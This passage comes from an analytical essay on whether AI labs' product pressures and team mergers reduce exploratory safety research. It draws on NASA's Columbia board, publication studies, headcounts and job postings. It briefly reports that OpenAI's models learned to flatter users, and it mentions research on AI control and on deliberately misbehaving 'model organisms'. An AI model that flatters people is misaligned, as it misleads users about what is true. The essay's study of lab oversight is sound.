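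Human feedback also made the models more useful and easier to sell, which most safety research does not. A product manager would have wanted it even without caring about long-term risk. The same manager would have less reason to want research that shows why a company should delay a model, or keep its reasoning readable even if it performs somewhat worse. Even human feedback can benefit the product more than the user, as OpenAI found when its models learned to flatter people.

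### The Columbia board's case for separation

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) criticized NASA's organization as well as its engineering. Warwick, in Flight International, summarized the board's finding as a "broken safety culture" in which cost and schedule took priority over safety. NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s.

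A presidential commission had given NASA a similar warning after the Challenger disaster of 1986, describing a "silent safety" system that lacked staff, independence and authority because of budget cuts. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a much stronger system, but found overconfident managers who relied more on layers of regulations than on the fundamentals of safety.

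The board wanted NASA to create an independent technical authority. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte told Warwick. Under the recommendation, published by Spaceflight Now, the authority would maintain the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could grant a waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting a standard. It would also analyze trends and hazards, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently check that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, so the managers responsible for the shuttle's budget and schedule could not cut its money.

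OpenAI's arrangement is almost the opposite. Its leadership has the final say on safeguards and was still working out the rules for Astra when it needed them. NASA's board would probably have seen this as a program setting its own safety margins.

Who decides what counts as an anomaly also matters at the labs. Foam had fallen off earlier shuttles without causing a disaster, and managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. OpenAI similarly failed to act in time on the early signs of the Hugging Face break-in. An independent group responsible for all such reports might have noticed the pattern sooner.

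#### Where the comparison fails

The board was mainly concerned with whether a known vehicle was safe to fly, which is closer to release testing than to exploratory research. Its argument is therefore a good reason to give testers their own budget and authority, but a weaker reason to put people who study future AI systems in a separate department. Still, the authority the board proposed would have had to do some research for its work on trends and hazards.

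NASA also had detailed specifications for the shuttle's parts, so an engineer could say exactly which standard a part had failed. AI researchers have few such standards, so an independent authority at a lab would have to invent many of the rules it enforced. To do that, it would need exploratory researchers who understood the newest models and training methods. It might not learn enough if it were too separate from the people building the models.

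NASA is a public agency, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board could recommend that it report to Congress every year on how it was carrying out these changes. Frontier labs are competing companies, and a lab that gave an independent authority the final say might lose customers to one that did not. That is an argument for requiring all labs by law to have such an authority, since a voluntary one would be under pressure whenever a competitor was about to launch.

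Even at NASA, independence did not solve the technical problem. Before the shuttle Discovery flew in July 2005, the agency had created more independent engineering capacity and, according to an outside task group, met the intent of 12 of 15 recommendations for resuming flights. btw.media reports that Discovery then lost a large piece of foam from a different part of its tank. NASA paused flights again and redesigned the tank. The added independence may have made it easier to pause, but engineers still had to find out why the foam came off.

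### What the labs publish

If product work crowded out exploratory research, the labs might publish less of it. Strauss and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and six American universities. With the help of an AI model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. They split credit for joint papers by the number of authors from each institution.

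About 16% of the companies' papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with a group of risks and settings that Strauss and colleagues considered especially important once people were using a product, such as misinformation, medicine, finance and persuasion. Just six company papers covered behavioral subjects such as sycophancy and addictive features, and no paper from either group studied addiction or relationships with chatbots.

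The labs published least on how people use their products, although product teams might be expected to study this. That finding does not fit the idea that products take over everything. One reason for the gap is that research on harm to customers could provide evidence for people suing the company. Strauss and colleagues also blame a long-standing interest in existential risk, which leads researchers to study what a model might do by itself. They think the labs do too much of this research, which critics of the reorganizations want to protect.

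Researchers rewarded for publishing have their own reason to avoid these subjects. One person told Rakova and colleagues that product problems may not have enough research merit, and that privacy rules can prevent researchers from publishing the data. A separate exploratory team would remove the pressure of launch deadlines, but its members might still choose subjects that impress other researchers over ones that matter to users.

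Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was particularly steep at Google DeepMind. They thought this was probably because of the lab's new responsibility for Gemini, and mentioned reports that the lab was holding back papers for competitive reasons. But the fall was in AI research publications in general, and publishing less doesn't necessarily mean doing less research.

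The study also allows only a rough comparison between exploratory research and release testing. It left out system cards, which contain much of the release testing, and its category for testing and evaluation includes both new methods and more routine work. It also did not count the roughly 13,000 citations of OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions.

#### Two counts from 2026

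Finke (2026), in *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, compared three labs' output up to the end of 2025. The sample included 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index. An AI model classified each work as safety or non-safety by its title. The share of safety work rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

Many people would expect the reverse, given how many safety researchers had left OpenAI, some of them for Anthropic. But a reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not included. Another noted that labs publish little of their work on making frontier models more capable, so outsiders can't calculate the true share. Finke admitted that the figures had a dubious connection to what they were supposed to measure. They are weak evidence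 against a decline at OpenAI and even weaker evidence of one at Anthropic.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a much larger sample, all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. It excluded one 2026 conference that had not yet taken place. An AI model identified 2,328 safety papers from their titles and abstracts. Safety papers' share of the total grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

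DeepMind researchers contributed to 107 of these papers, OpenAI researchers to 74 and Anthropic researchers to 51. The totals combine all years, so they cannot show whether a lab's output changed after it reorganized a team. Most of the recent growth came from outside these labs. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with full text available were linked to any of the labs, nonprofits, training programs or funders that the count tracked.

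The growth is good news for the field, but university researchers cannot easily replace every project a lab drops, since some require access to unreleased models. Conference papers also leave out much of what the labs do. The count included only nine papers on "control" (keeping a model safe even if it is trying to cause harm) and five on "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them). Anthropic publishes model organism research on the alignment blog that Finke missed.

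### Staffing and safety ratings in 2026

Staff numbers might be better evidence than publications because they include people whose work stays secret. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column from March 2026, gave a rough estimate of how many employees work on safety. According to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*, about 373 of more than 11,000 employees (3.4%) at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full time on safety, including about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

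The estimate gives an idea of scale, but the summary does not define safety work. The term might include filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT, and the people doing that could be very busy even as exploratory research disappeared. A figure for one date also cannot show a trend, and the percentage could be low because the company had hired many salespeople, even if it had lost no researchers.

Anthropic and OpenAI were hiring most for sales. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) covers positions open in early March 2026. Sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's openings, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 18%. Research accounted for only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, with no separate figure given for safety.

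These figures show that the companies were becoming more commercial, as former employees have said, but not that research teams were shrinking. A full team has no reason to advertise, and one advertisement can lead to several hires or none.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in July 2026, citing the company's wide range of tests and its work with various outside testers. OpenAI earned this rank after closing three long-term safety groups. Moving people toward testing may have helped, although the index did not examine this. A good grade for testing is little evidence of whether researchers have time to study dangers that no test covers yet.

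### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Nobody can run the ideal study, which would take several similar labs and reorganize safety research in a randomly chosen half. Researchers could compare a lab that merged its teams with one that did not, but there are only a handful of frontier labs, and they differ in size, leadership and products. They also react to each other. If OpenAI closed a team and Anthropic hired its members, Anthropic would look better partly because of what OpenAI had done, so comparing the two would be unfair.

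Departures also make it hard to judge the average researcher's experience. Unhappy researchers have more reason to leave and to explain themselves in public, so their accounts probably make the average experience look worse than it is. But if the most committed researchers leave, a survey of those who remain could make the average experience look better than it is, because the remaining researchers may never have wanted to do exploratory work. To avoid both biases, a study would have to follow the same people from before a reorganization until well after it, including those who changed employers.

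Much of the work is secret, and the rules on secrecy have changed. When a lab delays papers or its researchers advise only executives, the number of publications falls even if the amount of research does not. A paper may also take a year or more to appear, so a team that has stopped exploratory work can keep publishing old results for some time.

The labs reorganized while they were launching models faster, and Chen gave the faster pace as a reason for the merger at OpenAI. If exploratory research later declines there, the cause could be the merger, the pace or both. In the invented example, halving the number of launches gave the team of ten 180 more person-weeks for research without changing its manager. A study that ignored launch dates would wrongly attribute an effect of that size to the reporting line.

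A lab could use its own records to measure how many weeks its safety researchers spent on exploratory projects before and after their team merged with a product team, how long they worked without interruption, and how often a product team used their findings. It could compare these figures with launch dates to see whether any loss of research time began with the merger or with a busier schedule. An outside assessor could check the figures without publishing what the experiments were about.
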